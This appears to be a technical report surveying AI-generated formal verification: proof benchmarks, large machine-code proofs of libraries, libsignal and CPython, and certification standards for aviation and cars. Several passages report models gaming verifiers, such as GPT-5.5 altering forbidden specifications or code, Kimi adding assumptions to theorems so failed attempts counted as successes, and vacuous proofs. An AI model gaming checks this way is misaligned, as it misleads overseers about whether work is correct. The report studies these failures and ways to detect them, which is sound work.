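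Success rates on DafnyBench, which tests models on writing proofs for existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The gap between tested and proved code

A verifier rejects wrong programs as well as correct ones it can't verify, so its acceptance rate alone doesn't measure the checkability tax. For the same model and tasks, subtracting the share of programs that pass the verifier from the share that pass strong tests gives a first estimate of lost acceptance. Sorting the rejections by cause then separates wrong code, missing proofs and limits of the checker.

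On Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but completed a proof for only 3.6%, with one trial per task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) quotes figures of 72.6% and 4.9% for OpenAI's o3.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, made a more detailed comparison possible. Their benchmark has 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with a description in English, a Verus specification, a correct Rust program, a proof and a large set of tests. They asked ten models for each part separately and for everything at once, with one attempt per task. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results:

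| What GPT-5.5 received | What it had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 97.51% |
| Description and specification | Code | 84.49% |
| Specification | Code | 77.44% |
| Description | Specification | 57.16% |
| Specification and correct code | Proof | 13.82% |
| Description | Specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

The proof task gives the cleanest estimate of how often correct code is rejected, because the code is already correct and every failure is therefore a false rejection. None of the failures is due to a limit of Verus, since Xie and colleagues had a proof of each program, and Verus accepts all of these proofs. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 failed to produce a proof that Verus accepted for 86% of the programs.

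In 36% of these failures, GPT-5.5 had changed the specification or the code, which the task forbids. Syntax errors were even more common. That leaves at most 28% in which Verus could parse the answer but not complete the proof. A person who knew Verus well would have avoided most of the other failures, so the 86% reflects the models' command of the language more than the difficulty of the proofs.

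GPT-5.5 proved more programs when it received feedback from the verifier than when it only made repeated attempts. On a sample of 200 problems, ten independent attempts raised its proof rate from 10.5% to 20.5%. When it could revise its proof in response to Verus's error messages, the rate reached 48.5% after ten rounds.

The table also shows that adding the formal specification to the description lowered GPT-5.5's success at writing code, before any proof, by 13 percentage points. Models often copied specification-only types into the executable code. Some also translated a "for all" condition directly into a loop when a faster algorithm was available. Given both the description and the specification, GPT-5.5 wrote 24 programs that were too slow for the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 42.

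The benchmark also misses some of the effect of restricting code to what can be verified, because Xie and colleagues kept only problems that suit Verus. They screened 3,654 problems and dropped 1,916 that needed unsupported features, such as floating-point arithmetic, or complex data structures, such as priority queues. They attempted 1,360 and gave up on 354 (26%) when neither an AI agent nor a human expert could finish the proof in about 40 minutes. The hardest proofs were those showing that a greedy or dynamic-programming method finds the best answer. Programmers routinely solve problems like the excluded ones with ordinary tested code, so a full estimate of the restriction's effect would have to count them.

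Few other benchmarks allow the same calculation. Bursuc and colleagues do not report a comparable rate for tested code. In VeriBench, models translate Python programs into Lean and then write specifications and proofs for them, so a low score could reflect a bad translation as easily as a missing proof.

### Newer models on the same problems

By October 2026, the gap in proofs on VeriContest had closed. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the specifications and programs of 1,007 problems into Lean. This produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them.

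For each theorem, an agent received the code, the description and the restated specification. It had three hours and could submit up to 40 proofs for an official check, with unlimited trial runs of Lean. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and no theorem needed more than seven checks. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The whole run cost $1,792, or about $1.80 per problem.

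Changing from Verus to Lean does not explain the improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49 of them within ten rounds, including 18 on the first attempt. However, Opus 5.5 is newer than the Verus proofs, which became public in May 2026, so it may have seen some of them. No Lean proofs had been published for it to copy, although it could have remembered a loop invariant from a Verus proof.

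The translation into Lean is a possible weak point. Test suites confirmed 658 of the restated specifications. An AI agent reviewed 171 of the others individually, but only a sample of the remaining 178. For 27 problems, Serbanuta and colleagues had to re-encode part of the code or specification, for example by replacing characters with bytes. They found no specification that was wrong or weaker than the original. (They work for Asymptotic, which sells verification of this kind.)

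The ability is recent but no longer limited to the most expensive models. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher one. In another run of the full benchmark, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first, and Opus 5.5 then tried the ones it had failed to prove. Together they proved every theorem at a recorded cost of $643, but the true cost was somewhat higher because some usage records are missing.

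For problems like these, requiring a proof now rules out almost no correct solutions, and the remaining burden is mainly the time and money the proofs take. Xie and colleagues left 1,916 problems out of the benchmark as unsuitable for Verus, so the result does not show how requiring proofs would affect those.

### Agents on CLEVER

CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 tasks based on HumanEval. A model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write the program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, with ten minutes per task, the best systems completed one of the 161 tasks.

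Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with three AI agents that could run Lean and search its libraries. Each agent had one attempt per task in each run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had one hour per attempt, and Kimi K2.5, which ran on slower hardware, had four hours. By CLEVER's own standard, the best agent completed 59 tasks.

Many of the remaining failures came from the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. A common mistake was to write "the input is valid and the output is correct" instead of "if the input is valid, then the output is correct". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid. One task effectively requires a proof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory.

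The agents' explanations make it possible to sort the rejections by cause. When Claude had to write and prove programs for the reference specifications, it succeeded on 104 of 161 tasks. It argued that another 48 were impossible, and for 42 of those it blamed only the specification. It failed to finish the remaining nine.

On the 78 tasks with sound references and no other defects, GPT-5.4 proved its program correct in 92.3% of cases, Claude in 89.7% and Kimi in 67.9%. The median proving attempt with Claude cost $1.17, but attempts that ran out of time cost about $11 each. Recall of published answers probably doesn't explain the success rates, since complete proofs were public for only four of the tasks.

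These errors also affect older results. Bursuc and colleagues used CLEVER's Lean versions of the HumanEval tasks, so the combined success rate of 8.1% on those tasks probably understates what the models could do.

### Proofs for functions in real systems

HumanEval and VeriContest consist of short, self-contained problems. The 849 proof tasks that Yang and colleagues took from verified Rust systems are closer to working software. The model receives the code and specification and writes only the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could run Verus and read its standard library, and had no fixed limit on attempts. It proved 81% of the tasks, taking 7.2 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4 proved 64%, GPT-5 55% and o4-mini 41%.

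Sonnet 4.5's success rate was 100% for three of the code bases but only 37% for a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. The human proofs for the controller often strengthen an invariant until every step of the system preserves it, and the model rarely found the stronger version. It also failed when the developers of a large project had deliberately hidden a definition behind lemmas. It tended to keep looking for the definition, although the lemmas were enough.

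The tasks are easier than proving the same systems from scratch, because the model can assume the helper lemmas from the human proof. This means a person has already decided how to divide the proof into parts, which may be the hardest step. But Yang and colleagues left out every function that Verus can verify without annotations, so the remaining functions are harder to verify than average.

All the code already had a proof that Verus accepts, so the 19% that Sonnet 4.5 failed to prove were false rejections. Memorised answers cannot explain the model's success in general, because it proved 83% of the tasks from Atmosphere, a system that was not public until after the models' release.

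Sonnet 4.5 also wrote longer proofs than human experts, with a median of 24 lines compared with 9 on the tasks it solved. In one example, a single call to a library lemma was enough, but Sonnet 4.5 surrounded it with 16 unnecessary lines. A tool could remove such lines by repeatedly deleting some and rerunning Verus.

A high success rate on separate functions doesn't imply a high success rate on complete programs. If each of 20 functions had an independent 81% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only about 1.5% of the time. *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole Lean repositories, therefore counts a repository as solved only if every specification has a proof. With partial credit, easy specifications could raise the score even though the code may violate the unproved ones.

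The conditions in these experiments differ so much that their rates should not be read as a ranking:

| Study | Model and verifier | Supplied | Attempts and time | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, Dafny | Specification | 5 attempts, 10 for BigNum | 67.5% of 2,334 |
| Bursuc and colleagues | GPT-5, Lean | Specification | 5 attempts, 10 for BigNum | 17.9% of 2,361 |
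| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verus | Specification, code and lemmas | No fixed limit | 81% of 849 |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Verus | Specification and code | 1 attempt | 13.82% of 1,006 |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Verus | Specification and code | 10 rounds of repair | 48.5% of 200 |
| Sosso and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Lean | Specification | 1 agent run of up to an hour | 92.3% of 78 |
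| Serbanuta and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, Verus | Specification and code | 10 rounds, 3 hours | 98% of 50 |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, Lean | Specification, code and description | 40 checks, 3 hours | 100% of 1,325 |

### Type-constrained decoding

In all these experiments, the verifier checks an answer after the model has written it, but a checker can also intervene while the model is writing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or code. In type-constrained decoding, a checker tests whether the program, with each proposed token added, could still be completed without type errors, such as using a piece of text as a number. If not, it discards the token and tests the model's next choice.

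*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applied type constraints to the generation of TypeScript and reported less than half as many compilation errors and more programs that worked correctly. Type correctness is a much weaker property than a full specification, but the experiment directly tests how an incomplete checker affects a generator.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison with the same six models, using ten runs per setting and a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens per program. Unconstrained models passed more tests in nearly every setting. For Qwen-2.5 32B on HumanEval, at the least random setting, 82.3% of programs passed without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Since the model, tasks and tests were the same, this ten-point drop is an unusually direct measurement of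 how much the constraint reduced the pass rate.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to the checker rejecting valid code. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, and it doesn't let a function call one defined later in the program. When a model's most likely next token is the name of such a function, the checker forces it to choose a different token. The model then continues from code it was unlikely to write, and may produce rambling or repetitive code until it reaches the limit. The constrained Qwen programs even compiled less often (90.9% versus 98.1%), because unfinished programs usually don't compile.

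Code from some weaker models compiled more often with the constraint. At the most random setting, CodeLlama 34B's compilation rate rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, but its code passed slightly fewer tests.

Further training on programs that the checker accepts cut time-outs by 53–73% and narrowed the gap in correctness, or closed it in some cases. In another experiment, Biagiola and colleagues enforced only syntax, using checkers of varying completeness. A complete checker improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. With incomplete checkers, correctness was up to 97% lower than with the complete one.

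A false rejection therefore seems to do more damage while the model is writing a program than after it has finished. When a verifier rejects a finished program, the model can add an annotation or start again with the error message. It gets no explanation when a checker rejects a token, and has to continue from whichever token replaces it. Stronger models also gain less from checking each token, since they make fewer syntax and type errors.

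### Proofs that miss the intended requirement

Of the accepted programs that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated specifications.

The specification may also require almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples on HumanEval, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only general facts about them, such as that the program terminates. The examples of correct output were in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and tests only when the program runs.

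Vempaty and colleagues also found that only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. This low figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a postcondition can state the whole requirement without referring to anything else.

Their own system, VCG, requires such a reference, but an AI model also writes the specification. Of the programs VCG verified, 11.48% failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.82% on the LeetCode part of VeriContest. Some of these failures may come from the tests or the translation of Dafny into Rust. Plain Rust code from the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed Xie and colleagues' tests on fewer than 5% of VeriContest problems. The procedures and problem sets differ, but the figures give no reason to trust a proof against a model's own specification more than ordinary tests.

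Tests don't reveal every empty proof either. In one VeriContest problem, the program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search, but its postcondition required only that the result have two elements. Verus accepted the program, and it passed all the tests. A function that always returned [0, 0] would also have satisfied the postcondition.

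Human-written specifications have similar gaps. Sosso and colleagues' agents proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of CLEVER's flawed specifications, depending on the agent. Attempting proofs exposed only about half of the flaws, and comparing each reference specification with a second, independent one exposed most of the others. That comparison can still miss a flaw when no program can satisfy either specification, because CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them.

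A failed proof sometimes reveals a mistake. Yang and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to prove ten unfinished lemmas from Atmosphere, and it correctly reported that five of the specifications in the file needed changes. According to one lemma, removing the first element of a list leaves no other copy of that element, which is false for [1, 1].

Models can also get around the verifier. Lean's `sorry` marks a missing proof, and Verus's `assume(false)` makes everything after it provable. In Sosso and colleagues' early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was not allowed to change, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some failed attempts therefore counted as successes.

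Software can catch these tricks reliably. Serbanuta and colleagues require the theorem to match the original byte for byte, and they reject any proof that uses an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Weak specifications are harder to detect, but tests can help. Xie and colleagues built a tool that turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on deliberately wrong outputs. In the problem about positions in a sorted list, an early version of the postcondition accepted the wrong output [−9, −8]. The tool could handle 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found that 60 of them were too weak. People reviewed the other 152 and found 13 more.

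In total, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13% of the benchmark. The expert review took about seven minutes per problem, roughly twice the median time Opus 5.5 later needed for a proof.

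## The cost of machine-written proofs for existing software

Those experiments used short problems, or code that people had already written for a verifier. In the autumn of 2026, several teams had AI agents prove properties of widely used software whose developers had no checker in mind. The usual reason to restrict a generator's language is that ordinary code costs too much to prove, so there is less need for the restriction if such proofs are affordable.

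### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project grew out of fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, using small programs called entry points that pass input bytes to a library. Fuzzing can test only a sample of the possible inputs. Anthropic and the company Theorem had the model Claude prove that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

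The size limit is mild. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ different inputs of just 100 bytes, so no amount of fuzzing could cover even those.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Someone has to fix such a bug before the proof can succeed, but that work isn't part of the checkability tax.

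Proving only that the code doesn't crash probably made it much easier to cover 123 libraries. That property means the same thing for an image decoder as for a text parser, so nobody had to specify what each library should do. But a decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would also satisfy it.

Press accounts report that 391 lines of C needed some 630,000 lines of proof and that checks take from 30 minutes to several hours, and they put the price of proving OpenSSL at about $220,000. These figures are second-hand and good only for orders of magnitude. seL4, a far smaller program than OpenSSL, cost about $3 million at the $362 per line its team reported. But seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is specified to do, while the OpenSSL proof presumably shows only that certain entry points don't crash.

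Counts of the total proof text differ. One is about 180 million lines of Rocq, while Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude produced a billion lines. Both could be right if the larger number includes discarded drafts.

### Why a small program needs a large proof

All these proofs are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But proofs about machine code have to settle many things that the rules of C would otherwise take care of. On a RISC-V processor, the C statement `buf[i] = 0` can become two instructions:

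```
add  t0, a0, a1      (address = start of buf + i)
sb   zero, 0(t0)     (store a zero byte there)
```

A proof about the C code has to show that i is within the buffer. At the machine level, the proof must also show that the addition doesn't wrap around, that the process may write to the resulting address, and that the byte isn't part of a saved return address. It must then show that everything already proved about the rest of memory still holds after the write.

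The proof also has to cover code that the programmer didn't write. Before a C program reaches its `main` function, the C library sets up memory and prepares its own functions. Later it handles every request for memory and all input and output. A theorem about a whole run has to cover all of this, so most of the proof for a small program concerns start-up code, memory allocation and library functions. The 391 lines of C don't include any of that code, which is one reason the proof looks so long by comparison.

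The amount of hidden code depends on the C library. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a simple one, on RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes an attempt with the more common combination of x86 and the glibc library. A plain C program with glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as one with musl on RISC-V.

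During start-up, glibc calls `strcmp`, which compares two strings. The musl version has 14 instructions, four of them branches. For the processor that Zellic and V12 used, glibc picks a version that compares many bytes at once and has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Both versions do the same job, but the proof has to cover whichever one the program runs.

The two companies started in mid-September 2026 and published their first proofs on 30 October. One proof covers every run of a program from launch to exit, including heap allocation and reading and writing text. It shows that every run reaching `main` ends in a specified way. A run may still crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before it fails, such as what it can print. The proof also assumes one processor model and a kernel that never refuses the program memory.

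### Reusing proofs between programs

Since the 123 libraries were all linked against musl, a proof about musl's memory allocator should in principle apply to all of them. Leip makes a similar point about the proof checker and the processor model, which take a lot of work once but little for each program after that.

The line counts don't show much saving from reuse. Dividing 180 million lines by 239 entry points gives about 750,000 lines each, which is more than the 630,000 for the 391-line program. If the programs had shared a single proof of the start-up code and allocator, we would expect a lower average, unless the libraries' own code needed very long proofs. (With a billion lines, the average would be over 4 million.)

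Static linking may be part of the reason. It copies library code into each program, usually at a different address, and a theorem about the allocator at one address doesn't apply to a copy elsewhere unless someone states it for any address. Generalising the theorem takes some thought, so an agent may find it easier to prove the same thing again, which produces more text but doesn't necessarily take more work.

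### Signal's protocol in machine code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents from Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging app, without modifying its code. These properties go well beyond the absence of crashes. A person guides one agent in writing the specification in Lean. Other agents then write proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

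The properties concern how two people set up an encrypted conversation and keep changing its keys. One, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

The proofs are either symbolic or computational. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key. A computational proof treats the attacker as an algorithm with limited computing power, which is more realistic but makes the proof harder to write. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers, and a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the initial handshake against a future quantum computer.

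The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in a four-week project. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a model of 64-bit Arm instructions.

The verified program is a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the Signal app. It sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from effects such as how long a computation takes, as outside the proof. Leaving out key generation matters because predictable keys would ruin a conversation's secrecy even if every later step were correct.

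Signal's code is also a fairly favourable case for verifying existing software. libsignal is written mainly in Rust, so most of it had already passed the borrow checker, which may have left fewer memory errors that could block a proof.

### A Lean copy of CPython

Another way to deal with existing code is to translate it and prove things about the translation. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. An agent copies a function into Lean line by line, and the project runs the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs. The agent then proves a property of the copy, and a second agent looks for faults in the work.

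One such function counts the numbers in a Python `range`. Its Lean copy keeps the C code's wrap-around arithmetic. The proof shows that this function and a slower version for very large numbers always return the correct count, as does the code that chooses between them.

Only tests check that the copy behaves like the real program. In one case, the copy of the JSON encoder assumed that memory allocation always succeeds, and the agents proved a statement that is true of the copy but false of real Python. A proof about a copy therefore can't guarantee that the original C code is correct, although it may be a good way to find mistakes in that code. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

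By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review and 16% of CPython was complete. Progress was slow partly because many early proofs were correct but useless. Andrews and Zhang first asked for at least one proof about every function. The agents did this, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a separate review passed. A typical weak theorem is that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes satisfies this theorem, and so does one that is off by one when counting down.

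The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could pass the same proof. This check made the work take much longer. In the file `typeobject.c`, none of 142 functions passed the first review, and 135 had passed after the fifth. For `enum.py`, the number of accepted functions fell from 35 to 29 between the third and seventh reviews, then rose to 37 of 39. When a reviewer finds that an accepted proof is wrong about how Python actually behaves, the project withdraws everything that depends on that proof.

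### Proof ratios without human effort

The proof ratios of these projects have no common denominator:

| Project | Compared with | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem, one small program | 391 lines of C | about 630,000 | about 1,600 per line |
| AlphaProof Code on Signal | about 26,000 trusted lines | about 6.5 million | 250 per trusted line |
| CPython | 4,071 accepted functions | 613,318, including the Lean copies | at most about 150 per function |
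| seL4, for comparison | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 | 19 per line |

The ratio for the small C program is more than 80 times that of seL4, although its proof establishes much less about what the program does. The difference is partly due to the 391 lines leaving out the C library. For Signal, a fairer comparison is with seL4's 34 lines of proof per line of specification. This comparison still understates Signal's ratio, because its 26,000 lines include the processor model as well as the specification.

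When people wrote the proofs, line count was a reasonable measure of effort within a team. seL4's developers wrote 15,000 lines per person-year, and at that rate the Signal proof would have taken more than 430 person-years. Machine-written proofs also tend to be wordy. The size of the Signal proof is itself uncertain by a factor of two. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives it as "over three million lines", while the paper released the same day gives 6.5 million.

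Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, explains why a proof's length matters so little. Once the statement is right, the proof's contents don't matter in principle, as long as the proof exists. Langley allows two exceptions. Somebody has to repair the proof when the code changes, and checking a very complicated proof can use enormous amounts of memory.

### Tokens, checking time and review

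*please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using tokens as a stand-in for the mental effort a proof takes. It also considers measuring tool calls, computing operations and running time on a fixed processor. The post compares this with how project managers estimate the time a human team will need for a proof, based on how long the program took to write.

Tokens are a better unit than lines because a token count includes failed attempts. But the ratio of proof tokens to code tokens is hard to calculate for existing software, since people wrote most of the code and there is no token count for their work. A token from a large model also costs more than one from a small model. Money is probably a more useful unit for choosing between proof and testing, if the total includes the failed attempts and the time of the people who guided the agents. The four weeks reported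 for Signal are calendar time and don't show how many agents were running or what they cost.

Every change has to be checked, which takes time. The Linux kernel checks most eBPF certificates in microseconds, so nobody notices the delay. A check that takes between half an hour and several hours is tolerable before a release, but it would hold up a team that merges many changes a day. A proof about machine code also has to be redone or adjusted after changes that wouldn't affect a proof about the source, such as a new compiler version.

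Faster computers alone may not fix this, because generating verification conditions inside a proof assistant has not scaled so far, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in slides on its own verification tools. Adam Chlipala's group documented the scaling problem for Rocq, and Lean has it too. Andres Erbsen, an engineer at Google, has reduced it to a minimal test problem that developers can work on.

People still have to read the specification and the machine model. At an assumed rate of 100 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof, which is longer than the whole project took. The processor model is reusable, so a second project on the same type of processor would require less review. EconoTimes reports that the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review, but this helps only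 if they flagged the code that needs it.

A specification can be wrong even when experts wrote it and many people rely on it. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two bugs in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, and one in a correctness proof documented as complete. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, which had just stated that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both statements could be narrowly true, since an error in a specification isn't an error in the code.

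One way to test a specification is to check that it rules out known mistakes. Chaudhuri and colleagues put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Two bugs are a small sample, but they show that the theorems aren't vacuous. CPython's reviewing agent makes the same kind of check on every function.

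*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions. Both work for a company that sells help with this, but the CPython project ran into the problem independently. The paper's example is a developer at Anthropic who had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a success at finding bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

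### Restricting the environment instead of the code

These projects weaken the argument that code must be written for a checker before anyone can prove anything about it. The 123 libraries were not designed for proof, and nobody redesigned libsignal. If agents can prove properties of such code as it stands, a generator may use designs that a restricted language forbids, though they will require longer proofs.

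The projects did accept restrictions, mostly on the environment where the code runs. Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V and linked them with musl, while, as Leip quotes them, "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" with glibc. This limits the proof's use, because the theorem applies to a compiled program that hardly anyone runs. Zellic and V12 moved to the common processor and C library, but their model covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs that load at a fixed address.

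Threads would make the proofs considerably harder. In a single-threaded program, the state of memory after an instruction depends only on the state before it, but a second thread may change the data between instructions, so a proof has to hold for every order in which the threads' steps can interleave. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and most servers and phone apps run many threads for much longer. Good proof methods avoid listing every order, but they need invariants about which thread may touch which data. Rust's rules provide some of this information in advance, so restricted code would have an advantage here that the single-threaded results don't measure.

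Simple code also remains cheaper to prove. The two versions of `strcmp` show how large the difference can be for one function, and the simple version needs no special language. Whoever pays for the proof therefore has a reason to ask a generator for simple code, even when a checker could accept more elaborate code.

Hansen (2026) argues in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that a new language is necessary however good AI models become at proofs. The main reason is that verified code protects nobody unless working engineers use it in real applications, so they must know that such proofs are possible and be comfortable enough to ask for them. Proofs for existing libraries partly address this problem, because a developer could benefit from them without learning a new language, but they don't help an engineer decide what a new program should guarantee.

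### Forecasts of falling cost

Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream and could make it vastly cheaper. Kleppmann reasoned that a model's invented nonsense does no harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

This was largely right about invalid proofs. The problem in CPython was valid proofs of useless statements, which a proof checker accepts. Retrying a proof against Lean's kernel is automatic and takes little effort, but finding a weak theorem took further rounds of review by another agent, which can also be mistaken.

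The forecast of lower cost has good support so far. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on how to fund such work, described even codebases of under 200,000 lines as resource-intensive projects, although less risky than larger ones. The 2026 projects took weeks, while comparable proofs by people had taken years. It's harder to tell how fast the cost is falling, because each project proved a different property of different software on a different machine model. The clearest comparison of models on the same tasks still uses small problems, such as those in VeriContest. A similar test for real software would have a newer model prove the same compiled program against the same specification, and record the full cost each time.

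Keles, who also wrote about the subject in December 2025, thinks verification has become mainstream, and points to the number of new companies and to the leading developers of coding tools who now talk about it. That is evidence of interest and investment more than of use. Keles also warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems with the label can still have bugs.

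The published costs probably make proofs of existing software look cheaper than they are, because teams report their successes more fully than their failed attempts. The 239 entry points are only those with finished proofs. To estimate the cost of the next one, we would need to know how many others the agents tried, how much they spent before giving up, and whether they started with the easy libraries. Most of the companies involved also sell AI models or verification services. Andrews and Zhang say more about what went wrong. They used a strong model and had Lean check every proof, but 84% of CPython still had no accepted result.

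## Case reports from aviation, cars and other certified fields

A company that builds flight-control software has to convince an aviation authority that a proof is good enough, and the authority judges the evidence by a safety standard. How much a checking gate saves therefore depends on which other work the standard lets an accepted proof replace.

DO-178C is the standard for airborne software. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* (2017) explains that the guidance consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, is harmonised with it as far as practicable.

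### When a generator needs qualification

A developer must qualify a tool if the tool meets a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output, as Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, explains. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, also from a vendor, quotes the purpose: the tool must give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. DO-178C puts tools into three groups:

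1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Compilers and code generators belong here.
2. The tool checks software and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its result to justify dropping some other work.
3. The tool checks software and could miss an error, but replaces only the check that it automates.

Suppose an analyser proves that a program never divides by zero. If the developer uses the proof only to replace a manual review for the same error, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also drops the tests of what happens after a division by zero, criterion 2 applies.

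The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2, could miss an error, and replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3, could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

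A separate document, DO-330, lists the requirements for each TQL. DO-330 was adapted from DO-178, according to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, so qualifying a tool at TQL-1 resembles certifying flight software.

The qualification levels in the table strongly favour checking a generator's output over qualifying the generator itself. For level A software, a generator whose output nobody checks needs TQL-1, while a checker needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5. If the developer verifies all of the output, the generator needs no qualification. This matters a great deal for AI models, because it is hard to see how anyone could write the requirements and design documents that TQL-1 requires for a neural network.

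Here, though, "verified" means that the code meets every objective that applies to it, and a checker usually proves only some of what those objectives require. If the checker proves that AI-written code has no memory errors, people still have to review and test whether the code does its job, as they would for a colleague's code.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar result through a tool confidence level (TCL). A tool that can neither introduce an error nor miss one gets TCL1. For any other tool, the level depends on confidence that the rest of the process will prevent or detect the tool's mistakes: TCL1 for high confidence, TCL2 for medium and TCL3 for lower. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification. A strong gate can therefore move a code generator from TCL3 to TCL1, but only for the kinds of mistake that the gate can catch.

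### What formal analysis can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, states when a proof counts as evidence. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, the developer must justify every assumption, and the method must be sound. An unsound tool such as Alive2 could still help find bugs, but passing its check would not count as a proof.

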